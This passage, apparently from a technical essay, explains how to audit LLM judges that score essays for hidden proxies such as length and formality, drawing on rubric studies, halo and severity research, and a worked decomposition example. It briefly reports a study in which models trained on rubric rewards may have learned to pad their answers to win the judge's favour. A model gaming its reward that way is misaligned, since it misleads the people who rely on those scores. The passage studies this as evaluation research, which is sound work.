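Jung and colleagues tested the method on police stops in New York, where the decision is whether to frisk someone and the outcome is whether the person is carrying a weapon. They found that ordinary regressions, which control for everything on record, can seriously understate the disparity between racial groups.

The method works only if someone can measure the outcome, such as whether police find a weapon. Harvard wanted the "best" freshman class, in the words of its handbook for interviewers, and no record shows how much each student contributed to that. College grades would measure only the academic part. Harvard also has no outcomes for the people it rejected, so any prediction for them has to assume they would have done as well as similar students who got in.

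The measured outcome must also be free of the bias under investigation. For example, a company might use an LLM judge to score job applicants' written answers and supervisors' ratings to measure the new employees' performance. If the supervisors also mark down people who write in a non-native style, the first step will predict poor performance for such applicants, and the judge's lower scores will appear justified in the second. A count of machines repaired correctly would be a much safer outcome.

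Essay grading usually has no comparable measure to check grades against. Grades are meant to reflect the essay's quality, and the only other measure of that quality is another grader's score. Scholarship committees could use later results such as graduation, but a rubric that includes perseverance and service to others is meant to assess more than an applicant's chance of graduating.

### Using sub-scores as controls for an LLM judge

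An LLM judge's own criterion scores can be contaminated controls. If the score gap between richer and poorer scholarship applicants disappears after controlling for the judge's clarity scores, the poorer applicants' essays may have been harder to follow, or the judge may have lowered their clarity scores for harmless informal phrasing.

Running the regression with and without the doubtful score at least shows whether including it matters. In the Harvard case it mattered a great deal, and publishing only one version would have given a false impression of certainty. If the gap barely changes between versions, the researcher can move on to other explanations, but if it disappears in one of them, the next task is to find out what went into the sub-score.

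Harvard's alumni interviewers provided a second measurement of the same quality. They rated the two groups similarly, which is among the better reasons to doubt the admissions officers' ratings. But the interviewers met the applicants while the officers read about them, so nobody could tell whether the difference came from the raters or from the evidence. The comparison can be much cleaner with essays, because human graders can read exactly what the LLM judge read. The graders still need a clear definition of what they are rating. Two careful people can check each other's judgment of whether an essay describes a setback and how the writer responded to it. They can do little to check whether someone's personal qualities are "very strong" or only "generally positive", so a vague criterion makes a proxy hard to detect.

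Researchers can also use paired edits to test an LLM judge's sub-scores directly. The equivalent test at Harvard would have been to send matched fictitious applications, but Arcidiacono and colleagues explain that inventing the essays, letters and interviews in enough detail would be impractical. If paired edits show that informal phrasing lowers the clarity score of an essay that readers find just as easy to follow, a regression that controls for clarity cannot rule out that the judge is biased against informal phrasing.

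## Whether scoring each criterion separately removes the proxies

Scoring each criterion separately is the usual remedy for an overall grade that nobody can explain. Harvard's admissions officers scored several qualities separately, but the two sides in the lawsuit still disagreed about whether one vague score was biased.

Scoring each criterion separately can limit a proxy's effect on the total, but only to the extent that the judge keeps the proxy from affecting other criteria. In the scholarship rubric described earlier, clarity carries 10% of the weight. If a judge takes two points off clarity for harmless informal phrasing, the total falls by only 0.2 points. But if the phrasing makes the judge rate the whole essay lower, taking two points off every criterion, the total falls by two points.

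### Halo and severity

Research on human graders identified two relevant problems, halo and severity. Halo is the influence of an overall impression on the separate scores. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. The layout of a rubric may encourage it. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied a rubric from a large writing test for schools. They doubted that a grid whose criteria all have matching levels can validly measure a complex skill. A marker using such a grid can choose one level and repeat it for every criterion.

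Severity is a grader's general tendency to score high or low compared with other graders. Two graders can rank every essay identically even if one always gives 100 points less. Uniform severity isn't a proxy, because it shifts every writer's score by the same amount. It still affects who reaches a fixed passing mark, and it can create a gap between groups if different graders score each group.

### An audit of twelve judges

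In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance, then measured both problems in 12 judges from four providers. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English school essays. Each judge scored every essay three times, except for one judge that became unavailable before the English essays. An ENEM essay can earn up to 200 points on each of five competencies, or 1,000 in total. The table shows six of the judges.

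| Judge | Average ENEM score minus human average | Correlation with human scores | Halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The most lenient and the most severe judge differ by 219 points, but all 12 judges' scores correlate with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because it stays the same when a judge takes a constant amount off every score. The human scores come from online essay-correction services and may be too generous, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on them.

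Trained human raters differ much less than the AI judges. Two raters scored each English essay, and their average scores differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the 11 judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the range across 11 judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large.

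The rubric's format also changed severity. When 11 of the judges gave some of the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, in different directions for different judges. So if a judge's holistic scores are lower than its analytic ones, a researcher can't conclude that a proxy caused the difference.

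All five model upgrades that Sunkavalli examined also changed the judge's severity. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest shift was a fall of 19 points, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If a university upgraded its judge halfway through an admissions season, and applicants from poorer schools tended to apply late, the upgrade alone would open a score gap between them and other applicants, even if no essay contained a proxy.

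Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five upgrades, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. Scoring a fixed set of essays under both versions is a more direct check for such shifts. With 20 essays, it would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays.

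### Whether separate calls reduce halo

Criterion scores also correlate because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove each essay's general quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty from the scores, and measured halo as the average correlation between what remained of the criterion scores. On the ENEM essays, halo averaged 0.26 across the judges.

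When Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the criteria the trained raters had used, the judges looked better than the raters, whose values were between 0 and 0.26. The first comparison had shown the opposite, but in it the judges and the raters had scored different essays on different criteria.

| English essay set | Halo, LLM judges | Halo, two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
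| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, so there is no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli still treats the question as open. This is reasonable because the second comparison was not part of the original plan and the measure is unstable. The same human raters' halo scores ranged from 0 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in the other.

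In another unplanned test, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 ENEM essays with a separate call for each competency, so that no call contained the other scores. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. When a judge returns all its scores in one reply, it generates each score with the earlier ones in its context, which may explain the difference. This may also have contributed to the factor collapse on Arena-Hard Auto, where five criteria behaved almost like one.

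Halving halo doesn't necessarily halve the effect of a proxy, because each call still contains the whole essay, with its length, polish and phrasing, and the same feature can lower the score in every call independently. Testing this would require editing an essay's phrasing and comparing the effect on the total under both formats. Sunkavalli's audit included no such edits, and its essays carried no information about the writers' backgrounds.

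### Agreement with human scores under the two formats

Kucia and colleagues found that models agreed with people more closely on overall scores than on scores for separate criteria. Agreement for their strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was 0.60 on holistic scores, as reported earlier, but 0.41 on a set of learners' essays scored on three criteria and 0.32 on another set scored on six. The essays, writers and scales also differed between the two formats, so the scoring format may not have caused the gap.

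Separate scores did show where the model differed from the human raters. On the set with six criteria, Llama scored grammar 1.04 points lower than the raters did on a five-point scale, the harshness mentioned earlier, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. An overall score would have blended the two and hidden the fact that the harshness was mostly towards the mechanics of the language.

Scoring each criterion separately didn't clearly make the scores less dependent on length. On the holistically scored essays, length correlated with the human scores at 0.71 and with Llama's at 0.47. On the essays scored on six criteria, the correlations were 0.18 for people and 0.33 for Llama. Kucia and colleagues take the holistic result as a sign that the model conflates length with quality less than people do, but these correlations can't distinguish the effect of length from the effect of quality.

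Even an overall score can agree closely with human scores for one aspect of the writing. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* measured this with 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Three models scored each aspect in a separate prompt and also gave one overall score. The table shows how closely both kinds of score agreed with the human scores for three aspects.

| Model and prompt | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
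|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked for the aspect | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for an overall score | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked for the aspect | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, asked for an overall score | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, asked for the aspect | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, asked for an overall score | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted the human scores for all three aspects better than its own aspect scores did. For Qwen and Llama, this happened only with willingness to communicate, the vaguest of the three. The human scores partly explain this. The raters had scored each essay as a whole first, and their average overall scores correlated with their scores for these aspects at 0.98 or more, so anything that predicts the overall score will also predict every aspect.

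In a stricter test, graders must identify which aspects of an essay are unusually weak compared with the rest of the same essay, so judging its general quality doesn't help. On a scale where guessing scores about 12 and a perfect result scores 100, GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7 and a single human rater averaged 31.4. Separate prompts therefore yield a little information about individual criteria, about as much as one trained person provides.

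### When splitting the rubric makes grading worse

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of using a rubric. In the simplest, the model gets the whole rubric in one prompt. In criteria decomposition, a model turns the rubric into a tree of smaller, weighted criteria. In the list-of-items method, the model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each required element, and the answers are added up. In the fourth method, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail, and in the fifth, software searches for a better prompt.

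The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores as a share of the scale, so lower is better. The four tests used school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, written biology answers and records of AI agents trying to order DNA.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
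| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Automatic prompt search | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Scoring each criterion separately produced larger errors than using a single rubric for all five models tested, on both essays and harmful requests. On essays, the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o's error rose from 0.119 to 0.155. The list of items helped the three smaller models with the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, perhaps because small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. But there were only 48 of these answers, and the same method made all five models worse on the DNA orders.

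Dev and colleagues found that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker baseline graders, not with decomposition. Their version of decomposition also changed several things at once. A model wrote the new criteria, and software fitted the weights to 85 artificial examples, which may not have resembled the real ones. The test shows that this way of splitting a rubric can fail, not that splitting fails in general.

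In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had four models score two sets of essays and one set of summaries, both with one overall score and trait by trait. Trait-by-trait scoring agreed better with human scores in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but on one set of learners' essays it did worse with three of the four models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion. The main conclusions were the same whether the judges scored one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. With both methods, on criteria with several levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On learners' essays scored one criterion at a time, agreement averaged 0.38 among the three models and a cheaper classifier, but 0.18 between these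 judges and people. The judges may share a proxy, or the human raters may have followed a convention that the rubric didn't state.

### Proxies in the wording and number of items

Scoring criteria separately can introduce new proxies, because the wording of a criterion may influence the verdict regardless of what the answer contains. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this in HealthBench, a test in which clinicians wrote separate criteria for each medical conversation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judged whether chatbots' answers met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict those verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

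An unbiased judge could also produce this result, because some items are harder to meet than others and a classifier can learn which ones. For example, an item that demands the exact starting dose of a drug is harder to meet than one that asks for general advice. Longer items and items with words such as "not" failed more often, which could reflect either the judge's bias or the items' difficulty.

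Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two tests that held difficulty closer to constant. In the first, a model wrote two answers for each of 493 items, one meant to meet the item and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdicts were right for both answers in 37.7% of the pairs and wrong for both in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict. Coin flips would have been right for both answers in 25% of pairs, so this judge was only modestly better than chance, unless many of the answers didn't meet or violate the item as intended.

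The second test reversed the rubric item but left the answer unchanged. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one chatbot and 32.2% for another. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because in most of the other cases the judge decided that the answer met neither version, which can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both an item that requires the right dose and one that requires a wrong dose.

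If every applicant is graded on the same rubric items, a judge that fails an item because of the item's wording will fail nearly everyone on it. This lowers scores much as a stricter judge would, but it also changes the items' effective weights, because an item that nobody passes no longer separates applicants. When each question has its own items, as in HealthBench, the wording can make the answer to one question look worse than the answer to another.

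The number of items also matters. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives the example of a wrong answer about the capital of France that outscores the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. With three equally weighted items, the wrong answer would earn two thirds of the marks and the right one a third. Overlapping items have a similar effect because they credit one good feature several times. A rubric author who writes five items about presentation and one about accuracy makes presentation the main criterion, perhaps unintentionally.

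### Training a model on rubric scores

These weaknesses matter more when rubric scores serve as rewards in training. *Not All Criteria Matter* trained three small models with such rewards and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The test reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

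| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.8% | 30.1% |
| Trained with equal weights | 40.3% | 33.8% |
| Trained with weights by importance | 42.8% | 37.7% |

Training with equally weighted items raised the raw win rate by 12.5 points but the length-controlled win rate by less than 4, so about 70% of the apparent gain was associated with longer answers. Weighting the items by importance doubled the length-controlled gain to 7.6 points. The gap was smaller on Arena-Hard, where the same equally weighted training raised the raw win rate by 4.3 points and the style-adjusted rate by 3.5.

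This is a warning sign that the model may have learned to pad its answers, but it isn't proof. Longer answers can be more helpful, and LLM judges decided both tests, so the figures include any bias those judges share with the one that supplied the rewards. A clear demonstration would need rubric scores to rise while experts who don't know which model wrote each answer see no improvement.

### What the remedies achieve

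Explicit weights bring a small, fairly consistent improvement. On six sets of paired answers, scoring with the importance weights described earlier identified the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each set. As with reweighting judges' attribute readings, better agreement doesn't show that the weights are free of a proxy.

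Hong and colleagues' system, RULERS, combines three remedies. A model turns the rubric into a checklist, which the system locks so that the judge scores every essay on the same items. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and copies sentences from the essay as evidence. A program checks that the quotations appear in the essay and caps the score if too few do. Finally, the system adjusts its scores to match those that people gave to a sample of essays. The table shows agreement with human scores when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

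| Version | American school essays | Essays by learners of English | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.728 | 0.521 | 0.337 |
| Without the locked checklist | 0.699 | 0.481 | 0.314 |
| Without the evidence check | 0.690 | 0.470 | 0.328 |
| Without the adjustment to human scores | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.281 |
| One overall score, adjusted | 0.432 | 0.315 | 0.260 |

Most of the agreement on the school essays depends on the adjustment. Removing the checklist's lock or the evidence check lowers agreement by at most about 0.05 on any of the three sets. But the adjustment can't explain all of the agreement, because the single overall score was also adjusted and did far worse.

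Quoting evidence probably improves transparency more than accuracy. If a judge denies that an essay shows perseverance, the applicant can point to a sentence that shows it. But a quotation, like any other stated reason, doesn't prove what determined the mark.

The most direct way to correct a judge's severity is to use anchors, which are essays that people have already scored. On the ENEM essays, Sunkavalli found that the judges' typical error was 191 points without correction. Subtracting each judge's average offset cut it to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. The correction had a much larger effect on pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600 and the human scores as the standard, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

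A constant correction doesn't always fit. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were relatively generous to weak writers and harsh to strong ones, while on one set they did the reverse. The number of anchors needed also varies. Kucia and colleagues could usually detect a model's harshness towards learners' essays with only five anchors, but detecting one very small bias took 1,460.

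Anchors don't remove proxies. If a judge gives padded essays 20 points too many, subtracting the same offset from every score leaves those essays with the same 20-point advantage. More flexible adjustments can strengthen a proxy. RULERS fits its trait scores to human scores, so if the human markers rewarded polish, the fit gives more weight to the traits in which polish counts most.

### Qualities that no item names

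The main objection to splitting a rubric, made by Sadler, is that good work may have merits no item covers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own system, where short quotations may not capture qualities such as coherence across a long text. An essay could earn full marks for a clear thesis, relevant evidence and a sound conclusion even though its parts barely connect.

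There is little direct evidence on how much a checklist loses. Gunjal and colleagues found that an overall score trained a better model than a fixed sum, which is consistent with the objection, though their judge saw all the criteria. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, the 12 most consistent raters of the learners' essays agreed more on the overall score (0.58) than on any of the ten separate aspects (0.41 to 0.54). This shows that single aspects are harder to score reliably, but not that the overall score captured something the ten aspects missed. The average overall scores followed individual aspects almost perfectly, so there was little left for an unnamed quality to explain.

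Most of these studies measure agreement with human scores, which can't settle the dispute because the human markers may rely on a proxy themselves. Agreement falls if a checklist stops an LLM judge from rewarding length as the markers do, but it also falls if the checklist leaves out a real merit such as originality. Either explanation could account for the result of RAND's essay test, because the experts had marked with a holistic rubric.

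A rubric can leave some room for merits it doesn't name without leaving the whole score open. It could add one item for any other strength, give it 10% of the weight, and require the judge to name the strength and quote the passages that show it. On a five-point scale, that item could change the total by at most 0.4 points, which also limits how much a proxy could affect the total through it.

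## How to audit a holistic AI judge, with a worked example

Redesigning a rubric can limit a proxy's effect on the total score, but it doesn't show whether the judge relies on one. To find out, an audit breaks the overall scores into factors that people can measure independently. Regressions and group comparisons come first because they only suggest possible proxies, which an edit can then confirm.

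| Step | Status for LLM judges |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the purpose, criteria and permitted trade-offs | Carried out in tests |
| 2. Measure each factor without using the judge | Carried out, mostly for features a program can count |
| 3. Fit the scores with and without unnamed features | Carried out, often with the judge's own sub-scores |
| 4. Compare pass rates between groups | Carried out |
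| 5. Split the group gap by factor | Carried out on human scores, proposed for LLM judges |
| 6. Confirm suspects with edits | Carried out many times |
| 7. Test sensitivity to unmeasured factors | Carried out in other fields, proposed for LLM judges |
| 8. Compare alternative scoring rules | Carried out for accuracy, proposed for group gaps |
| 9. Repeat after each model change | Carried out for severity and agreement, proposed for the rest |

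Most studies of LLM judges carry out only a few of these steps, and the full sequence is a proposal.

The steps all use the same invented example. A university's honours programme receives 1,000 essays, 600 from applicants who paid the application fee (group A) and 400 from applicants with a fee waiver (group B). An LLM judge gives each essay one overall score from 1 to 10 for how well it argues its case. Essays that score 7 or more pass.

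### Setting the standard and measuring the factors

The people responsible for the decision first write down what the score is for, what counts towards it and which trade-offs they accept. They can set limits on each criterion's weight or, as Pan and colleagues also suggest, judge a few sample pairs and have a program work out the limits from those judgments. In the example, the staff decide that the score should reflect a clear claim, relevant reasons and a fair treatment of objections, with reasons counting at least as much as either of the others. Length and formality should not count. The staff need to settle this before they see any results, because otherwise they could claim that whatever drives the scores had been a criterion all along.

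The auditor then measures each factor without the judge, because the judge's own sub-scores may be influenced by the bias being tested, which would make them unreliable controls. A program counts the words and uses contractions and slang to rate formality on a five-point scale. Two trained readers, who know neither the applicant's group nor the judge's score, rate the quality of the argument from 1 to 10.

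Countable text features predict marks for some criteria better than for others. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that varied vocabulary, word length and the share of rare words helped predict human marks for vocabulary. For structure and formatting, no measured feature had a correlation above 0.4 with the marks. Several features predicted both vocabulary and syntax marks, so a feature doesn't always correspond to a single criterion.

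An auditor can't assume that only the machine rewards length. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), human essay scores correlated with length at 0.73, while the models' scores correlated at 0.24 to 0.51, with a median of 0.42. After controlling for the median model score, the correlation between length and human scores was still 0.64. If the readers in the example also reward length, their argument ratings will absorb part of length's effect. Asking them to list each distinct reason before they rate the argument would make that less likely.

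### Fitting the scores and comparing pass rates

The auditor regresses the judge's overall scores on argument quality alone, then adds length and formality. On held-out essays, R² rises from 0.50 to 0.56. In the larger regression, the predicted overall score rises by 0.60 points for each additional point of argument quality, 0.25 for each additional 100 words, and 0.15 for each additional point of formality, so length and formality may be hidden criteria.

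Next come the pass rates. In group A, 180 of 600 essays pass (30%), and in group B, 84 of 400 pass (21%). The impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, which is below the four-fifths guideline. Income is not a protected trait, so the guideline serves here only as a familiar benchmark. To check whether chance could have produced the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error, using the overall pass rate of 26.4%:

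z = (0.30 − 0.21) ÷ √(0.264 × 0.736 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 3.2

If both groups had the same underlying pass rate, a gap this large would appear about twice in a thousand audits. The size of the disparity is much less certain than its existence. The 95% interval for the ratio of pass rates runs from 0.56 to 0.88, so the true ratio could be above 0.80.

Pass rates also discard information. In the TOEFL study, Gayed used half-point scores to find gaps that the broad bands could hide. So the auditor in the example also compares average scores, which are 6.1 for group A and 5.6 for group B.

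### Splitting the gap by factor

Economists have a standard method for dividing such a gap, the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Kitagawa published an early version in 1955, and Oaxaca and Blinder applied the idea to wages in 1973. Oaxaca started from the ratio of men's to women's earnings, which he wrote as G + 1, and separated it into two parts:

ln(G + 1) = ln(D + 1) + ln(men's productivity ÷ women's productivity)

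Here D measures discrimination. If men and women were equally productive, the whole gap would count as discrimination. Nobody observes productivity directly, so researchers use regressions on characteristics such as education and experience.

Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, gives the general form. For essay scores it becomes

average score of A − average score of B = Σ bⱼ(x̄Aⱼ − x̄Bⱼ) + U

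For each factor j, x̄Aⱼ and x̄Bⱼ are the two groups' averages and bⱼ is the factor's weight. The sum is the explained part of the gap, and U is the unexplained part. The weights from the regression above give the following split.

| Factor | A's average minus B's | Weight | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | 0.30 points | 0.60 per point | 0.18 |
| Length | 80 words | 0.25 per 100 words | 0.20 |
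| Formality | 0.40 points | 0.15 per point | 0.06 |
| Unexplained | | | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 0.50 |

"Explained" means only that the groups differ on a factor associated with higher scores, and that factor may be an indefensible proxy. As Jann stresses, the unexplained part includes every relevant difference that the researcher didn't measure, so it isn't a measure of discrimination.

The split also depends on whose weights the auditor uses. If each group has its own regression, with intercepts aA and aB and weights bAⱼ and bBⱼ, there are two equally correct versions:

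With A's weights: gap = Σ bAⱼ(x̄Aⱼ − x̄Bⱼ) + (aA − aB) + Σ x̄Bⱼ(bAⱼ − bBⱼ)

With B's weights: gap = Σ bBⱼ(x̄Aⱼ − x̄Bⱼ) + (aA − aB) + Σ x̄Aⱼ(bAⱼ − bBⱼ)

Suppose each additional 100 words is associated with 0.20 more points in group A and 0.30 in group B. Length then accounts for 0.16 points of the gap using A's weights and 0.24 using B's. In a wage study, a difference between the groups' weights might mean that employers reward men and women differently. But an LLM judge that sees only the text applies the same model and prompt to everyone, so other explanations are likely. Extra words may count for less in essays that are already long, and group A's essays are longer. The judge could also be responding to an unmeasured feature that is more common in one group, such as signs of the writer's background.

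The choice of weights can reverse a conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) examined deaths among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, where men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to men's mortality with women's weights but subtracted 0.7 points with men's weights, although the second figure was not statistically significant. With linear regression, at least one part of the split changed sign in 27 of 139 subsets of the data, but only 2 of those reversals were significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a more complex model, 76 subsets had reversals, 19 of them significant. More complex models therefore don't solve the problem, and Quintero and colleagues advise researchers to report the results with both sets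 of weights.

Using a single set of weights for both groups avoids having to choose one group's weights. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists several ways to get that set, which are a simple average, an average weighted by group size, and a regression on both groups together. Jann warns that the regression can shift part of the unexplained gap onto the measured factors, and recommends preventing this by adding a variable for group membership. The weights in the table come from a regression that includes this variable, so its coefficient is exactly the unexplained 0.06.

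Jann also found that most studies report the parts of a gap without any margin of error, even though both the weights and the group averages vary from sample to sample. If the standard error of the length weight is 0.025 and essay lengths have a standard deviation of 180 words, the interval for the 0.20 of the gap attributed to length runs from about 0.13 to 0.27. If the unexplained part of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.08, its interval runs from −0.10 to 0.22, so there may be no unexplained gap.

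### A decomposition of real essay scores

Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, applied the idea to persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6, and students eligible for federal assistance programmes scored 0.67 points lower on average than the others. To separate what students wrote from how they wrote it, the researchers had a language model rewrite each essay in several styles while keeping its argument. They then trained a separate scoring model on each group's human scores and used the models to predict how raters would have scored the rewrites.

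An essay's average score across its rewrites represents its content, and the difference between the original's score and that average represents its style. Content accounted for 69% of the score gap between the two groups (about 0.46 points), style for 26% (0.17 points), and differences between the groups' scoring models for 5% (0.03 points). The share due to style rose from about 25% in grade 6 to over 40% in grade 11.

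These figures rest on the assumption that rewriting doesn't change the argument. If the language model improves weak arguments more than strong ones, the content gap will look too small. No human rater saw the rewrites, so the rewrites' scores are all predictions. Kunievsky and Pertusi describe the split as an account of the existing scores, not as a forecast of what would happen if schools taught everyone the same style.

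The design would suit an LLM judge better than it suits human raters. The judge can score the rewrites itself, which makes the two prediction models unnecessary, and the 5% term disappears because one judge scores everybody. Kunievsky and Pertusi also describe a simpler version, in which a model rewrites every essay once into the same neutral style. The gap that remains after rewriting is the content part, and the amount by which the gap shrinks is the style part. An auditor should use a different company's model for the rewriting, in case the judge scores prose from its own model family higher.

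### Confirming a suspect with an edit

Length accounts for the largest part of the gap in the example, so the auditor tests it first. For 200 of the essays, the auditor adds 100 words of filler to a copy and has the judge score both versions. Independent readers confirm that the filler contains no new reasons. The longer versions score 0.15 points higher on average, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.22.

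That is well below the regression's 0.25. Group A's essays are 80 words longer on average, so the part of the gap caused by length itself is closer to 0.12 (0.15 × 0.80) than to 0.20. The other 0.08 may come from something that usually accompanies length, such as fuller development of each reason, which the readers' ratings only partly captured.

Even 0.12 is an estimate, because filler differs from the words applicants write. Filler probably makes an argument harder to follow, which should lower the score, so the reward for length alone might exceed 0.15. The calculation also assumes that 80 extra words affect short and long essays equally. The auditor can check this by comparing the effect in each.

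The auditor should also read the judge's reasons for its scores on the edited essays. If the judge praises "thorough development" in the padded versions and never mentions length, its reasons conceal the effect of length on its scores. Marioriyad and colleagues made the same comparison by counting how often judges acknowledged the false labels.

### Allowing for factors nobody measured

The edit settles whether filler affects the score, but the regression results still depend on what the auditor measured. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn a result. One common summary is the robustness value, which Cinelli and Hazlett proposed in 2020. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that a hidden factor weaker than this value in its link with the outcome must be stronger than it in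 its link with the suspected cause, and the reverse. The formula is

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

where f² is the square of the weight's t-statistic divided by the degrees of freedom. For length, t is 0.25 ÷ 0.025 = 10 and there are 995 degrees of freedom, so f² is about 0.10 and RV is about 0.27. To reduce the length weight to zero, a hidden factor would have to account for about 27% of the remaining variation in length and 27% of the remaining variation in scores. That is a lot for a factor that two careful readers missed.

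A weaker factor could still explain the difference between the regression and the edit. Reducing the weight from 0.25 to 0.15 removes 40% of it, so we multiply f by 0.4. This gives an RV of about 0.12, so a hidden factor that accounts for 12% of each would be enough. Fuller development of reasons could plausibly be that strong.

Another version, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022), estimates how much of a gap would remain if one group had the other's distribution of some factor, and how far hidden causes could change that estimate. For the honours programme, the factor could be length and the hidden cause private tutoring, which might make essays both longer and better argued. Jung and colleagues include a hidden yes-or-no factor in their risk-adjusted regression and vary how common it is, how strongly it affects the decision and how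 strongly it affects the outcome. The honours programme has no measured outcome, so it couldn't use their method.

### What the auditor may conclude

| Finding | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates of 30% and 21% | Group B passes less often, and chance is an unlikely reason. | The judge is unfair to group B. |
| 0.18 for argument quality | The readers rated group A's arguments somewhat higher. | The programme can justify this part of the gap, whatever the readers' own biases. |
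| 0.20 for length | Longer essays score higher even when the readers rated the arguments equal. | Length causes 40% of the gap. |
| 0.15 from adding filler | Length is a proxy for this judge and prompt, and causes roughly 0.12 of the gap. | Every applicant in group B loses 0.12 points. |
| 0.06 for formality | Formality is worth testing with an edit. | Formality is a second proxy. |
| 0.06 unexplained | The data can't distinguish it from zero. | The judge has no other bias. |

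The length finding is the best supported, and it would matter even if there were no gap between the groups, because the staff had decided beforehand that length shouldn't count. The audit can't determine how much of the remaining gap the programme should accept. Group B's applicants may have had less help with their essays, and statistics can't settle whether a fair competition should allow for that.

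Removing the length effect would reduce the average gap from 0.50 to 0.38 points. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8 and the programme still passes 264 essays, the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to about 0.77, still below 0.80.

### Searching for a better scoring rule

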